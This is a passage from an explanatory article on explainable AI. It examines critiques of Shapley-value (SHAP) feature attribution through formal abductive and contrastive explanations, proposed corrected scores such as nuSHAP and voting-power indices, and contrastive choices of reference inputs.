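A function counts toward these percentages if even one of its 16 inputs shows the problem, so they make the problem look more common than it is for a single prediction. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for 105,184 of the 1,048,544 inputs, or about 10%, and has the largest score for 1,664 inputs, or about one in 630. Nearly every function gives an irrelevant feature a nonzero score for some input, but this is the mildest failure because a small score need not change the ranking.

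Two of the failures in the table involve scores with the same sign, because a defender might attribute the others to differences in sign. In one of Marques-Silva and Huang's examples, the output is 1 only if x1 = 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. They explain the input (0, 0, 0, 0), whose output is 0. The only AXp is {x2, x3, x4}, so x1 is irrelevant, while changing any one of the other features changes the output. Yet x1 has the largest score, 0.172, against −0.120 for each of the others.

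A defender could say that the positive score is informative because x1 = 0 makes an output of 1 more likely on average, and so counts against the actual output of 0. Marques-Silva and Huang reply that x1 plays no part in producing the 0 or changing it. They add that irrelevant features often have scores with the same sign as relevant ones, so one can't tell them apart by sign.

Most of these functions were not fitted to any data, so the counts don't show how often trained models are affected. Huang and Marques-Silva's first paper also tested decision trees trained on six benchmark datasets with 0/1 features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for between 3.1% and 59.4% of inputs, depending on the dataset, and for more than half of inputs in three of the six. In one dataset, irrelevant features took at least two of the top three places for about a quarter of inputs. However, no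 relevant feature scored exactly zero in any of these trees.

Huang and Marques-Silva used the same trees to test the SHAP software, which estimates Shapley values. Its ranking of the features matched the exact Shapley ranking for only 113 of 3,200 inputs (3.53%). Better estimates could fix this mismatch, but they would not remove the conflict between exact Shapley values and feature relevance.

### Any number of features

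In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva proved that the problem is not limited to models with only a few features. For any number of features from three upwards, there are functions for which an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score, and from four upwards, there are some for which it gets the largest score.

Their proof that relevant features can score zero covers every odd number of features from three upwards. In the simplest case, x3 is a switch that makes the model return x1 when x3 = 0 and x2 when x3 = 1. At (1, 1, 1) the output is 1, and the AXps are {x1, x2} and {x2, x3}, so the switch is relevant. If only x1 is known, learning that x3 = 1 lowers the expected output from 3/4 to 1/2, because the output now depends on the unknown x2. If only x2 is known, learning x3 raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1. If neither or both are known, learning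 x3 makes no difference. The two effects have equal weight and cancel, so the switch scores 0, while x1 scores 1/8 and x2 scores 3/8.

The same cancellation occurs if the switch chooses between two copies of a larger function, as long as the copies use separate features with matching values. Two copies with m features each, plus the switch, make 2m + 1 features, so the total is odd. Huang and Marques-Silva add one more feature to get functions with an even total, in which a relevant feature scores 0 and an irrelevant one does not.

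The proof shows that the failures exist for larger functions, but not that they are common. With nine features, the switch construction gives at least 65,534 functions in which a relevant feature scores zero, out of about 10^154 possible functions. Huang and Marques-Silva call their lower bounds fairly loose and leave the true frequencies to future research. The NeurIPS conference, which published Lundberg and Lee's paper on SHAP, rejected their paper in 2023. Huang and Marques-Silva disclose the rejection and recommend reading the reviews.

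### More values, more classes and published models

Another possible objection was that all these models had 0/1 features and outputs. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva therefore studied features with several values and models that choose among several classes. They began with small constructed examples, including the two-feature family above, then examined two decision trees from earlier publications.

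The first tree makes a medical diagnosis from nine features, including age, vomiting, neck stiffness and whether the patient lives in a rural or urban area. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 151 of its 768 possible inputs, or 19.7%. The second tree classifies fruit as ripe or unripe, and the same thing happened for 82 of its 486 possible inputs, or about 17%.

One input to the medical tree describes a patient older than five who lives in a rural area, isn't vomiting and has no petechiae (small spots caused by bleeding under the skin). Age and area together guarantee the tree's output, and so do age and the absence of vomiting. No AXp includes petechiae. Yet petechiae scores −0.143, about three times the size of the 0.045 scores for area and vomiting. Someone using the scores to decide which details to double-check would put petechiae ahead of two features that can help guarantee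 the output.

Huang and Marques-Silva also used five public datasets to build decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin. In these diagrams, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for between 11.5% and 33.3% of the inputs they tested. These results are stronger evidence than the counts over all four-feature functions, because the models came from real applications or standard datasets. But the models were small, and the calculations assumed that all combinations of feature values were equally likely. In practice, some combinations of symptoms are far more common than others, which would change the scores.

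A feature that belongs to no AXp would remain irrelevant under a stricter definition of an explanation. One could also object that the definition of an AXp allows explanations of different sizes for the same input, and accept only those with the fewest features. These would all still be AXps, so none would contain the feature.

### The link to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that has been changed, usually very slightly, so that the model gives a different output. Researchers use them to test how robust a model is. In the same paper, Huang and Marques-Silva measure the change by counting the features that differ (the Hamming or l0 distance), and they don't limit how far any one feature can move. They call an adversarial example minimal if no smaller set of the changed features is enough to change the output.

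They prove that a feature is part of some minimal adversarial example if and only if it is relevant. If an adversarial example changes an irrelevant feature, another always exists that leaves that feature unchanged and changes only some of the same features. So the adversarial examples that change the fewest features never change an irrelevant one.

These examples with the fewest changes can miss relevant features, though. In a four-feature model from *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, when x3 = 0, the output is 1 only if x1 and x2 are both 1. When x3 = 1, the model returns x1 if x4 = 0 and x2 if x4 = 1. At (0, 0, 1, 1) the output is 0. Setting x2 to 1 changes it, and so does setting x1 to 1 and x4 to 0. The first way needs fewer changes, but the second is also minimal because neither of its changes works alone. So x1, x2 and x4 are relevant and x3 is not. Yet the Shapley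 value of x4 is 0, while that of x3 is 0.083.

Huang and Marques-Silva present this link as further support for their case. It shows that relevance matters to people who study robustness, and that a Shapley ranking is a poor guide to which features an attacker would need to change. But the features changed in a minimal adversarial example form a CXp, so the link isn't independent evidence against the scores. It gives someone who doubts that importance should mean membership in a CXp no new reason to accept that definition.

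### Regression and continuous models

All the models so far except the running example were classifiers. A Shapley calculation has to treat their classes as numbers, even though the average of "ripe" and "unripe", for example, has no obvious meaning. In a 2024 paper, Létoffé and colleagues set out to show that the failures also occur without this problem, in regression models, whose outputs are real quantities such as prices or probabilities.

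The definitions need a small adjustment for regression models, because almost any change to the input shifts the output slightly. Létoffé and colleagues treat two outputs as the same if they differ by at most a threshold δ, chosen by the user. Fixing the features in an AXp then guarantees that the output stays within δ of the prediction, while changing the features in a CXp can move it further away.

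This makes relevance depend on the threshold. In the two-feature model, x2 is irrelevant at (1, 1) for any δ below 1/2. If δ is 1/2 or slightly more, fixing x2 = 1 keeps the output within δ of 1, since the only other possible output is 3/2. Then {x2} is also an AXp, so x2 is relevant. Létoffé and colleagues avoid this by choosing a smaller threshold. The zero score for x1 is a failure with either threshold.

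The two-feature model has only three possible outputs, so their next example is a model whose features and outputs can take infinitely many values. Both features range from −1/2 to 3/2. The model returns x1 if x1 is at least 1/2. Otherwise it returns x2 + 1 if x2 is at least 1/2, and x2 − 2 if not. At (1, 1), x1 = 1 guarantees the output of 1, so x2 is irrelevant, but the Shapley value is 0 for x1 and 1/2 for x2.

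This model's output jumps as x1 or x2 passes 1/2, and those jumps might explain the result. The next example is Lipschitz continuous, meaning the output can't change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Researchers often seek this property because it limits how much a small change in the input can affect the prediction. Both features now range from 0 to 2. The output is 1 whenever x1 = 1, below 1 when x1 is lower and above 1 when x1 is higher. The other feature, x2, only affects how steeply the output rises with x1.

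In one version, when x2 is 1 or less, the output rises by 1 per unit of x1 up to x1 = 1, and by 2 per unit after that. As x2 goes from 1 to 2, the slope below x1 = 1 rises from 1 to 8, and the slope above it falls from 2 to 1. The expected output for every set of known features is the same as in the two-feature model, so the scores at (1, 1) are again 0 for x1 and 1/4 for x2.

In this example, the critics' most striking, any change to x1, however small, changes the output, while x2 can take any value without affecting it as long as x1 stays at 1. The example doesn't rely on arbitrary class numbers or jumps in the output, but it does need slopes carefully chosen to make the effects of x1 cancel exactly. Létoffé and colleagues don't estimate how often a trained regression model would come close to this.

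The slopes still change abruptly at some points, so the model is not differentiable everywhere. Létoffé and colleagues outline a way to remove these corners by replacing the function in a narrow strip around each one with polynomials that join smoothly to the rest and leave the averages unchanged. The polynomials can be chosen to give the model any required number of derivatives, so requiring a smoother model does not rule out the failure.

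### What the critics conclude about published work

The critics have changed their minds about what is at fault. In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called the use of Shapley values for explanation, and every tool based on it, "fundamentally flawed". In their first paper, they also doubted that a new definition could help much. For some kinds of model, Shapley values are quick to compute, but determining which features are relevant is not. A score that was zero exactly for the irrelevant features would reveal which features are relevant, so it could not be quick to compute for those models unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

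By the 2026 overview, the critics accepted Shapley's formula but blamed the value function, and they had proposed a replacement based on AXps. The overview calls scores misleading unless every irrelevant feature gets zero and every relevant one gets a nonzero score. A single irrelevant feature with a nonzero score, however small, therefore makes the scores misleading.

Létoffé and colleagues reject the argument that SHAP's popularity and its role in discoveries reported in leading journals show that it works. They also think it is not enough for subject experts to check whether the scores look sensible, because such checks are error-prone when the model is complex. They conclude that the most significant findings in the many publications that build on SHAP "ought to be reassessed".

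The counterexamples give researchers a reason to check findings that rest on treating a high score as evidence that a feature helped determine a prediction, or a zero as evidence that it didn't. They don't show which findings are wrong. That depends on what each study used the scores to claim and whether a direct test of the model would support its conclusions.

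## Do formal explanations refute Shapley values?

The critics' counterexamples are arithmetically correct, but they count against Shapley values only if a feature should score zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Létoffé and colleagues build this rule into their definition of "misleading". A defender who rejects the rule can accept every counterexample and conclude only that a feature's average effect and its membership in an AXp are different properties.

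Huang and Marques-Silva anticipated this reply in 2023 and argued that an irrelevant feature should have no importance, but whether that is right depends on what the score is for.

### Effects elsewhere and effects that cancel

A defender of Shapley values might begin by noting that x2 can affect the output of the two-feature model. It is irrelevant at (1, 1) because x1 = 1 alone determines the output there. But when x1 = 0, changing x2 from 0 to 1 raises the output from −1/2 to 3/2, more than any other change to a single feature. The Shapley calculation includes this increase because it averages over inputs with x1 = 0 whenever x1 is unknown, while relevance at (1, 1) doesn't depend on it. The null player axiom doesn't require x2's Shapley value to be zero, because x2 changes the expected output when x1 is unknown.

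Critics consider this the defect. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) point out in *The Explanation Game* that changing the outputs in parts of the input space that have no bearing on the prediction can give the scores almost any values. Both sides describe the calculation accurately. Facts about applicants with x1 = 0 don't help an applicant with x1 = 1 who asks what determined their own result, but they matter to someone who asks why that result differs from the average, because the average includes those applicants.

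The zero for x1 needs a different defence, which is that x1's effects cancel out and a residual or a separate interaction score would reveal them. Anyone who defends the zero this way concedes that a SHAP score of zero can't show that a model ignores a feature.

Such zeros also occur outside invented models. In the published decision tree for medical diagnosis, Huang and Marques-Silva found two inputs, out of 768, for which the patient's area has a Shapley value of 0 although it belongs to an AXp with age, seizures and headache. The tree outputs 1 for both patients, so adding area to the other three features raises the expected output from below 1 to exactly 1. For the Shapley value to be 0, area must lower the expected output when added to some other sets of features, offsetting its positive contributions.

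### Class labels as numbers

Several of the counterexamples treat the names of classes as quantities. Marques-Silva and colleagues themselves call the expected value ill-defined when classes are mere categories. The decision tree with three features, which gives outputs of 0, 1, 4 and 7, shows how much this can matter. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, sets it beside a tree that is identical except that 2 replaces 4 and 3 replaces 7. The scores at (1, 1, 2) are:

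| Labels | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 7 | 0 | 0.083 | −0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.278 | 0.028 | −0.222 |

If the labels are only names, these trees are the same classifier, and {x1} is the only AXp in both. Changing the labels takes x1's score from zero to the largest of the three, so the zero was due to the labels. However, the irrelevant features x2 and x3 have nonzero scores under both sets of labels.

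This objection doesn't apply to most of the evidence. When a model has two classes coded 0 and 1, the expected output is the probability of class 1, and swapping the codes only reverses the signs of the scores. The counts over all functions of four 0/1 features therefore still hold, as do the regression examples.

Létoffé and colleagues also tried a simple fix. They replaced the model's output with 1 if it matches the prediction they want to explain and 0 if it doesn't, then ran SHAP as usual. A feature's score then measures how much revealing the feature raises the probability of that prediction, on average. Across six small trees with 112 possible inputs in total, standard SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 inputs, and the modified version did so for none. But for a model with two classes, the replacement either changes nothing or swaps the 0s and 1s, so the failures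 found in such models remain.

### "Exactly 1" and "at least 1"

Like Shapley values, relevance depends on the question. So far, we have asked why the two-feature model's output is exactly 1. Suppose instead that the output is a credit score, that the pass mark is 1, and that the applicant asks why the score is at least 1. Every input except (0, 0) passes. x2 = 1 is now enough by itself to guarantee a pass, because the output is then 1 or 3/2. Both {x1} and {x2} are therefore AXps, so both features are relevant.

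To get Shapley values for this question, we replace the output with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. That turns the model into "x1 OR x2", and each feature scores 1/8, as in the "1 OR 1" example. The table adds a third question, why the output is at most 1.

| Question at (1, 1) | AXps | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why exactly 1? | {x1} | 1/2 | 0 |
| Why at least 1? | {x1}, {x2} | 1/8 | 1/8 |
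| Why at most 1? | {x1} | 3/8 | −1/8 |

An output is exactly 1 when it is both at least 1 and at most 1, and each score in the top row is the sum of the scores in the other two rows. The score for x2 is zero because 1/8 and −1/8 cancel. Knowing that x2 = 1 makes the output more likely to reach 1 and, by the same amount, more likely to exceed 1. So x2 matters to someone who needs an output of at least 1, but someone who needs exactly 1 can ignore it as long as x1 = 1.

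However, turning the output into a yes-or-no answer does not always make the two measures agree. In the bottom row, x2 is irrelevant but still has a Shapley value of −1/8.

This dependence also affects the critics' own work. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé and colleagues explain the same model, treating two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a threshold of 0.5. An output of 3/2 then counts as the same as 1, so their question becomes "why at least 1?". By their own definition {x2} is an AXp, although they list {x1} as the only one. A smaller threshold corrects the error, but whether x2 is relevant still depends on the choice of threshold.

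### Why the critics insist on relevance

Marques-Silva gives an example in which relevance looks like the right standard. A model outputs 1 if any of its four features is 1, and the input is (0, 0, 0, 1). This is like an alarm with four sensors when only the fourth has tripped. The only AXp is {x4}, and Marques-Silva calls the other features absolutely unimportant.

If all inputs are equally likely, x4 has a Shapley value of about 0.234 and each silent sensor has a value of about −0.057. The negative values make sense as evidence, because learning that a sensor is silent makes an alarm less likely. But someone who asks why the alarm went off wants to know about sensor 4, and a list that also gives the silent sensors a share of the result answers a different question.

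The critics reply that people do read SHAP scores as answers to this kind of question, and that the method's originators encouraged them to. Marques-Silva quotes Štrumbelj and Kononenko's assurance that the scores will reflect "any effect the features might have" on the output. An ordinary reader would take this to rule out a score of zero for x1 in the two-feature model, where x1 has an effect in both orders. This criticism is well supported, because it requires only that the scores do less than their originators said, not that scores should track relevance. But it is a criticism of how people have described the scores, and a more careful description would answer it.

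### The costs of a guarantee

Abductive explanations also have a weakness, because an AXp must hold for every combination of feature values, including those that never occur. Suppose again that x1 and x2 always have the same value in the data. The input (0, 1) then never occurs, and among the inputs that do, x2 = 1 guarantees an output of 1. So x2, which is irrelevant across all four inputs, becomes relevant when we consider only the realistic ones. The interventional value function has the same weakness. To avoid it, users of AXps need some description of which inputs are possible.

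A guarantee can also require a long list of features. If a model predicts a house price as a weighted sum of twenty features, none with a weight of zero, then changing any one of them changes the price, so the only AXp contains all twenty. Every feature is relevant, and the explanation doesn't show which matter most. Allowing the price to vary within some threshold can shorten the list, but the features on it then depend on the threshold.

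The third difficulty is computation. According to Marques-Silva, programs can find one AXp quickly for decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and models whose output only rises with each feature. The problem is hard in theory but usually manageable in practice for random forests and boosted trees. Recent methods work for some neural networks, but Bayesian networks are still too hard.

In *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024) acknowledge how much computation formal explanations take, and add that people need a way to summarise them. A single prediction can have many AXps, and a list of these sets doesn't rank the features. This is one reason the critics now want scores too.

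### A different game

In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but reject the value functions that earlier researchers chose, including Sundararajan and Najmi's single baseline. They set three conditions for a better value function. A feature must score zero if and only if it is irrelevant. Renaming the outputs must leave the scores unchanged, as long as no other output gets the same name as the prediction. The value function must also work for classes with no numerical order.

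Their proposal meets all three:

v(S) = 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise

If we reveal the features in a random order, at some point the known features guarantee the prediction. A feature's score is the share of orders in which it completes that guarantee. In the two-feature model, x1 completes the guarantee in both orders, so x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0. In the "1 OR 1" example, whichever feature comes first completes it, so each scores 1/2.

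The medical tree gives a less obvious case. For the patient described earlier, age and area together guarantee the output, and so do age and the absence of vomiting. Only the order of these three features matters. Age completes the guarantee unless it comes first, so it scores 2/3. If age comes first, whichever of the other two comes next completes it, so area and vomiting score 1/6 each. Petechiae, which SHAP ranks above both, scores 0.

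A feature gets credit exactly when it is relevant. If a feature belongs to an AXp, the rest of that AXp doesn't guarantee the prediction, so the feature completes the guarantee whenever exactly those others come before it. Conversely, if a feature completes a guarantee, the known features now contain an AXp. This AXp must include the new feature, because otherwise the prediction would already have been guaranteed. Every contribution is 0 or 1, so none can cancel another.

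The scores are the same if we start from contrastive explanations. A group now has a payoff of 1 if changing its features can change the output. A feature completes such a group in one order exactly when it completes a group that guarantees the output in the reverse order, so averaging over all orders gives the same scores. Létoffé and colleagues prove a general version of this result that also applies outside machine learning.

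The new game closely resembles one that Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik used in 1954 to measure voting power. They scored each voter by the chance of casting the vote that turns a losing coalition into a winning one. In the new game, the features are the voters, and a coalition wins if it guarantees the prediction.

The corrected score needs no reference distribution, so it avoids the choice between conditional and interventional value functions. But it lacks much of what people use SHAP for. It has no sign, so it can't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output, and the scores always add up to 1 rather than to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction.

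The corrected score can also hide large differences in the size of features' effects. Suppose a model computes 100·x1 + x2 for two independent 0/1 features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. At (1, 1), the SHAP scores are 50 and 0.5. Both values are necessary to guarantee an output of exactly 101, so the corrected score gives each feature 1/2. If outputs within 1 of the prediction count as the same, fixing x1 alone is enough, and the corrected scores become 1 and 0. SHAP is better for someone who wants to know how much each feature added relative to the average, and it needs no threshold.

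The correction also makes exact computation harder. Létoffé and colleagues show that computing the corrected scores exactly is NP-hard even for some kinds of logical circuit for which fast algorithms compute exact SHAP scores. For a model small enough to write out as a complete table, exact computation remains fast relative to the size of the table.

### nuSHAP

Marques-Silva and colleagues built a prototype, nuSHAP, that estimates the corrected scores. It draws random orders of the features and counts how often each feature completes a guarantee. They drew enough orders to put each estimate within 0.0015 of the true value with at least 98.5% probability.

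Checking a guarantee against a complex model would take too long, so nuSHAP checks it against a sample of inputs with known predictions. A set of features passes if every sampled input that matches the explained input on those features has the same prediction. Marques-Silva illustrates this with the input (1, 1, 1, 1), whose prediction is 1, and a sample of seven inputs. The prediction is 0 for four of the seven: (0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0).

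The value x1 = 1 rules out all four, and the values x2 = 1 and x4 = 1 do so together but not separately. The AXps for this sample are therefore {x1} and {x2, x4}, and the corrected scores are 2/3 for x1, 1/6 each for x2 and x4, and 0 for x3.

These guarantees hold only for the sample. If the model also outputs 0 for (0, 1, 0, 1), which the sample leaves out, then the values of x2 and x4 don't guarantee the prediction. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations are accurate for the data but may not be for the model. Similarly, nuSHAP guarantees a score of zero only for features that are irrelevant within the sample.

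To compare nuSHAP with SHAP, they trained five kinds of model on eleven datasets and explained 50 randomly chosen inputs from each dataset, or 20 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. For each explanation, they gave nuSHAP the same inputs that SHAP had generated as its sample. They compared the two feature rankings by rank-biased overlap, which measures how many features the rankings share in first place, in the top two and so on down to the top five, with each step counting half as much as the one before. The score is 1 for identical rankings and 0 if the top fives share no features.

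| Model | Dataset | Features | Mean overlap | SHAP (seconds) | nuSHAP (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | adult | 14 | 0.37 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Logistic regression | corral | 6 | 0.53 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Decision tree | iris | 4 | 0.84 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Decision tree | mux6 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | connect_4 | 42 | 0.21 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | spambase | 57 | 0.41 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
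| Nearest neighbours | spectf | 44 | 0.20 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Boosted trees | clean1 | 166 | 0.12 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| Boosted trees | coil2000 | 85 | 0.05 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Boosted trees | dna | 180 | 0.17 | 23.0 | 4.5 |
| Neural network | MNIST | 784 | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

These figures come from ranking SHAP scores from the most positive to the most negative. Ranking them by absolute size makes little difference for most datasets, but it raises the mean overlap for dna from 0.17 to 0.43. The overlap for individual predictions also varies widely around these averages. For adult, a dataset used to predict people's income, it ranged from 0.08 for one person to 0.96 for another.

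Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that SHAP's rankings are misleading in almost all of the tests, but this assumes that the corrected score, nuSHAP, is the right standard. The overlap between the two rankings shows only that they disagree, and it would be the same whichever was right. Deciding between them without that assumption would require testing both on a task that neither definition settles in advance.

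The disagreement also has several possible sources. SHAP estimates its scores imprecisely, nuSHAP's guarantees cover only a sample, and the two programs estimate different quantities. The number of features matters too, because two random rankings of the four iris features would agree on first place a quarter of the time, while two random rankings of 784 pixels almost never would. Neighbouring pixels can also carry nearly the same information, but the measure treats them as unrelated features.

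SHAP was faster on five datasets, mostly small ones, and nuSHAP was faster on the other six. Since nuSHAP reused inputs that SHAP had already generated, its times may understate how long it would take on its own.

### Other scores from the same explanations

The survey *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) cites several ways to turn AXps into scores besides the corrected Shapley value. Jinqiang Yu, Alexey Ignatiev and Peter Stuckey introduced one of them, formal feature attribution, in 2023. A feature's score is the share of AXps that contain it. For the patient in the medical tree, age appears in both AXps and scores 1, while area and vomiting appear in one each and score 1/2. An irrelevant feature always scores 0.

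Computing the exact score requires listing every AXp, and the number of AXps can grow exponentially with the number of features. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey therefore also worked on approximations. A later method, which they developed with Graham Farr, can be stopped at any time and returns its current estimate.

In *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, Létoffé and colleagues show that several scores of this kind correspond to existing measures of voting power. Formal feature attribution is close to the Holler-Packel index, which counts the smallest winning coalitions that include a voter. The Deegan-Packel index instead splits the credit for each of those coalitions equally among its members. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) draws on the Banzhaf index, which gives every group of voters equal weight. Outside explainable AI, *Shapley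 Revisited* (2025), a paper about explaining database query answers, also addresses the critique of SHAP and suggests further measures derived from the Shapley value as possible remedies.

These scores can disagree with one another. Consider a model that outputs 1 if x1 = 1, or if x2 = 1 and at least one of x3 and x4 is 1. At the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the AXps are {x1}, {x2, x3} and {x2, x4}. The SHAP scores below treat all inputs as equally likely.

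| Score | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal feature attribution | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Deegan-Packel index | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Corrected Shapley value | 7/12 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| SHAP | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Formal feature attribution ranks x2 first because it appears in two AXps. The corrected Shapley value ranks x1 first because x1 can determine the output alone, and the Deegan-Packel index ties them. SHAP ranks the features in the same order as the corrected score. The critics' rule separates relevant features from irrelevant ones, but all four features are relevant here, so the rule can't determine which ranking is right. That depends on whether the user cares more about a feature that can determine the output alone or one that appears in more AXps.

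## Can Shapley values say why this output rather than another?

An applicant who expected a smaller loan but was refused may ask why the model refused rather than offering less. SHAP scores compare the refusal with the model's average output, which may not be the comparison the applicant has in mind. The applicant's contrastive question is about one specific alternative, or foil, whereas a CXp can involve any change of output.

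### Foils in philosophy and psychology

Different people may need different explanations of the same event. Peter Lipton, who set out his account in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), illustrates this in *Making a Difference* with a famine in India. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years. But if other countries had the same drought, it doesn't explain why India had a famine and they didn't. The Indian government's failure to store food might explain that.

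Lipton proposes that to explain why P happened rather than Q, we should look for a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. Suppose Smith has paresis, a disease caused by untreated syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's syphilis explains the contrast if Jones never had syphilis, but not if Jones had it too. Lipton admits this is too simple, because two cases usually differ in several ways, and some of the differences may have opposing effects. Feature attribution could help, since it divides the gap between two outputs among the features that differ.

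A user who names a foil needs an answer that takes it into account, whether or not contrasts need their own theory of explanation. Some philosophers doubt that they do. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) reports that David-Hillel Ruben thinks traditional theories can handle them.

Psychologists have studied where the foil comes from when nobody names one. Kahneman and Miller (1986), in *Norm Theory*, argue that people often judge an event against alternatives that the event itself brings to mind, rather than against expectations they had formed beforehand. For example, Marty rarely cries, and nobody else is crying at his aunt's funeral, but an observer who knows that he loved his aunt and is given to emotional displays may still be surprised if he doesn't cry. The observer compares Marty's behaviour with an imagined alternative, which an average of past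 cases would not supply. People also keep some features fixed when they imagine alternatives. For instance, when they imagine how an accident could have been avoided, they change only some of the events that led to it.

The computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed this research in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) and found that people explain an event relative to another that didn't happen, and usually pick one or two causes rather than listing them all. He also found that citing causes is more effective than citing probabilities. A contrastive question can be easier to answer than a plain "why?" because one needs to know only what differs between the two cases, not every cause of the event. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg credit this point to Lipton in *Explainable AI* (2017).

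### The average as a foil

Kumar and colleagues use Miller's findings to argue that SHAP gives people the wrong kind of explanation. One can read SHAP scores as an answer to "why this output rather than the average output?", but there may be no real case with the average output. In the two-feature model, the average is 3/4, while the only possible outputs are −1/2, 1 and 3/2. If a model returns 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, its average output is the approval rate, which no applicant can receive as a decision.

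Kumar and colleagues also use an example about beetles from Miller's review to support their objection that a Shapley value averages over every comparison, while people care about some more than others. Either of two mutations makes a beetle's wings grow longer than normal, but only at certain temperatures. Lipton held that people prefer necessary causes. The temperature is necessary, but neither mutation is, because the other has the same effect. People would therefore cite the temperature to explain why this beetle has long wings and another doesn't, even if they knew which mutation was responsible. Kumar and colleagues object that a Shapley value would instead divide the credit among the temperature and the mutations.

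The example is less damaging if the user only wants a ranking. Suppose a model returns 1 for long wings and 0 otherwise, and all eight combinations of temperature and mutations are equally likely. For a beetle with both mutations at the right temperature, the Shapley value is 11/24 for temperature and 1/12 for each mutation. Temperature, the necessary cause, ranks well above the mutations, although a person would leave the mutations out entirely.

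### Choosing the comparison

A user can replace the average with a different foil. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game: Explaining Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Values*, start with the option that Sundararajan and Najmi favour, which fills in the unknown features of the explained input x from a single reference input r:

v(S) = f(x_S, r_rest) − f(r)

The Shapley values of this game add up to f(x) − f(r), so they divide the difference between two actual outputs among the features. Merrick and Taly prove that an interventional score is the average of these single-reference scores over the reference distribution. This holds because the interventional value function is an average over reference inputs, and the Shapley value of an average of games is the average of their Shapley values. The conditional value function can't be split up this way, because it averages only over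 the reference inputs that match the known features, and that set shrinks as more features become known.

For the two-feature model at (1, 1), where the output is 1, the single-reference scores are:

| Reference input | Its output | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 3/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

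The zero for x1 is the average of two opposite answers, and a reader who sees only the average learns neither. The value x1 = 1 is part of the reason that the output is 1 rather than the lower −1/2, and the whole reason that it is 1 rather than the higher 3/2.

Choosing a foil also gives Lipton's answer about the beetle. If the foil is a beetle with the same two mutations but living at the wrong temperature, temperature scores 1 and the mutations score 0. If the foil is a beetle at the same temperature with neither mutation, temperature scores 0 and each mutation scores 1/2.

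Merrick and Taly found similar cancellation in models trained on real data. One model predicted 210 bicycle rentals for a certain hour. The hour of the day had an average score of only 3 rentals, compared with 47 for temperature, but it had the largest absolute score in over 60% of the single-reference comparisons. Another model gave a well-educated person a surprisingly low probability of earning more than $50,000. Education's average score was −0.01, but when Merrick and Taly grouped the reference inputs that gave similar scores, education averaged +0.08 in a group with 28% of the reference inputs and −0.47 in a group with 2%.

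They recommend that users first state a contrastive question, then choose reference inputs that match it, and examine the spread of the scores as well as the average. To explain why a student got a B+, for example, one might compare the work only with submissions that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all submissions. They tried this on a loan model that had rejected a high-income applicant after predicting a 0.28 risk of default. When the applicant was compared with all applicants, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received a score of 0.00. When the comparison was with accepted applicants only, they received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, together almost a third of the total. The number of recently opened accounts had the highest score in both comparisons, so changing the reference group added reasons for the rejection but left the main one the same.

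### Reference inputs that fit the question

In *Rational Shapley Values*, Watson (2022) develops this idea into a method for tailoring the reference inputs to the person asking. These inputs must have the outcome the person wants to compare with, and they must match the person's case on any features the person wants to hold fixed, such as age. Their other features vary in a plausible way. Watson then computes ordinary Shapley values against this group. Holding some features fixed resembles what Kahneman and Miller say people do when they imagine alternatives.

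In Watson's example with German credit data, a model approves applicants whose predicted probability of success is at least 0.74, and the average prediction is 0.70. Watson looked at 189 rejected applicants with predictions between these two values. Ordinary SHAP scores compare these applicants with the average, so they explain why the applicants did slightly better than average, not why the model rejected them. Watson instead compares them with applicants whose predictions were 0.76 or higher. He compares one invented applicant, Ruth, with successful applicants who have similar demographic characteristics. The length of her loan then counts against her, while its size counts slightly in her favour.

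Watson also wants the choice of reference group to reflect what people value. In one example, a model predicts how diabetes will progress in two patients with identical medical data. Bert refuses to give up carbohydrates and Ernie refuses to give up fat, so Watson chooses different reference groups for them. The most important feature for Bert is then body mass index, which scores 94.9 for him and 42.6 for Ernie. For Ernie it is blood pressure, which scores 66.9 for him and 29.2 for Bert.

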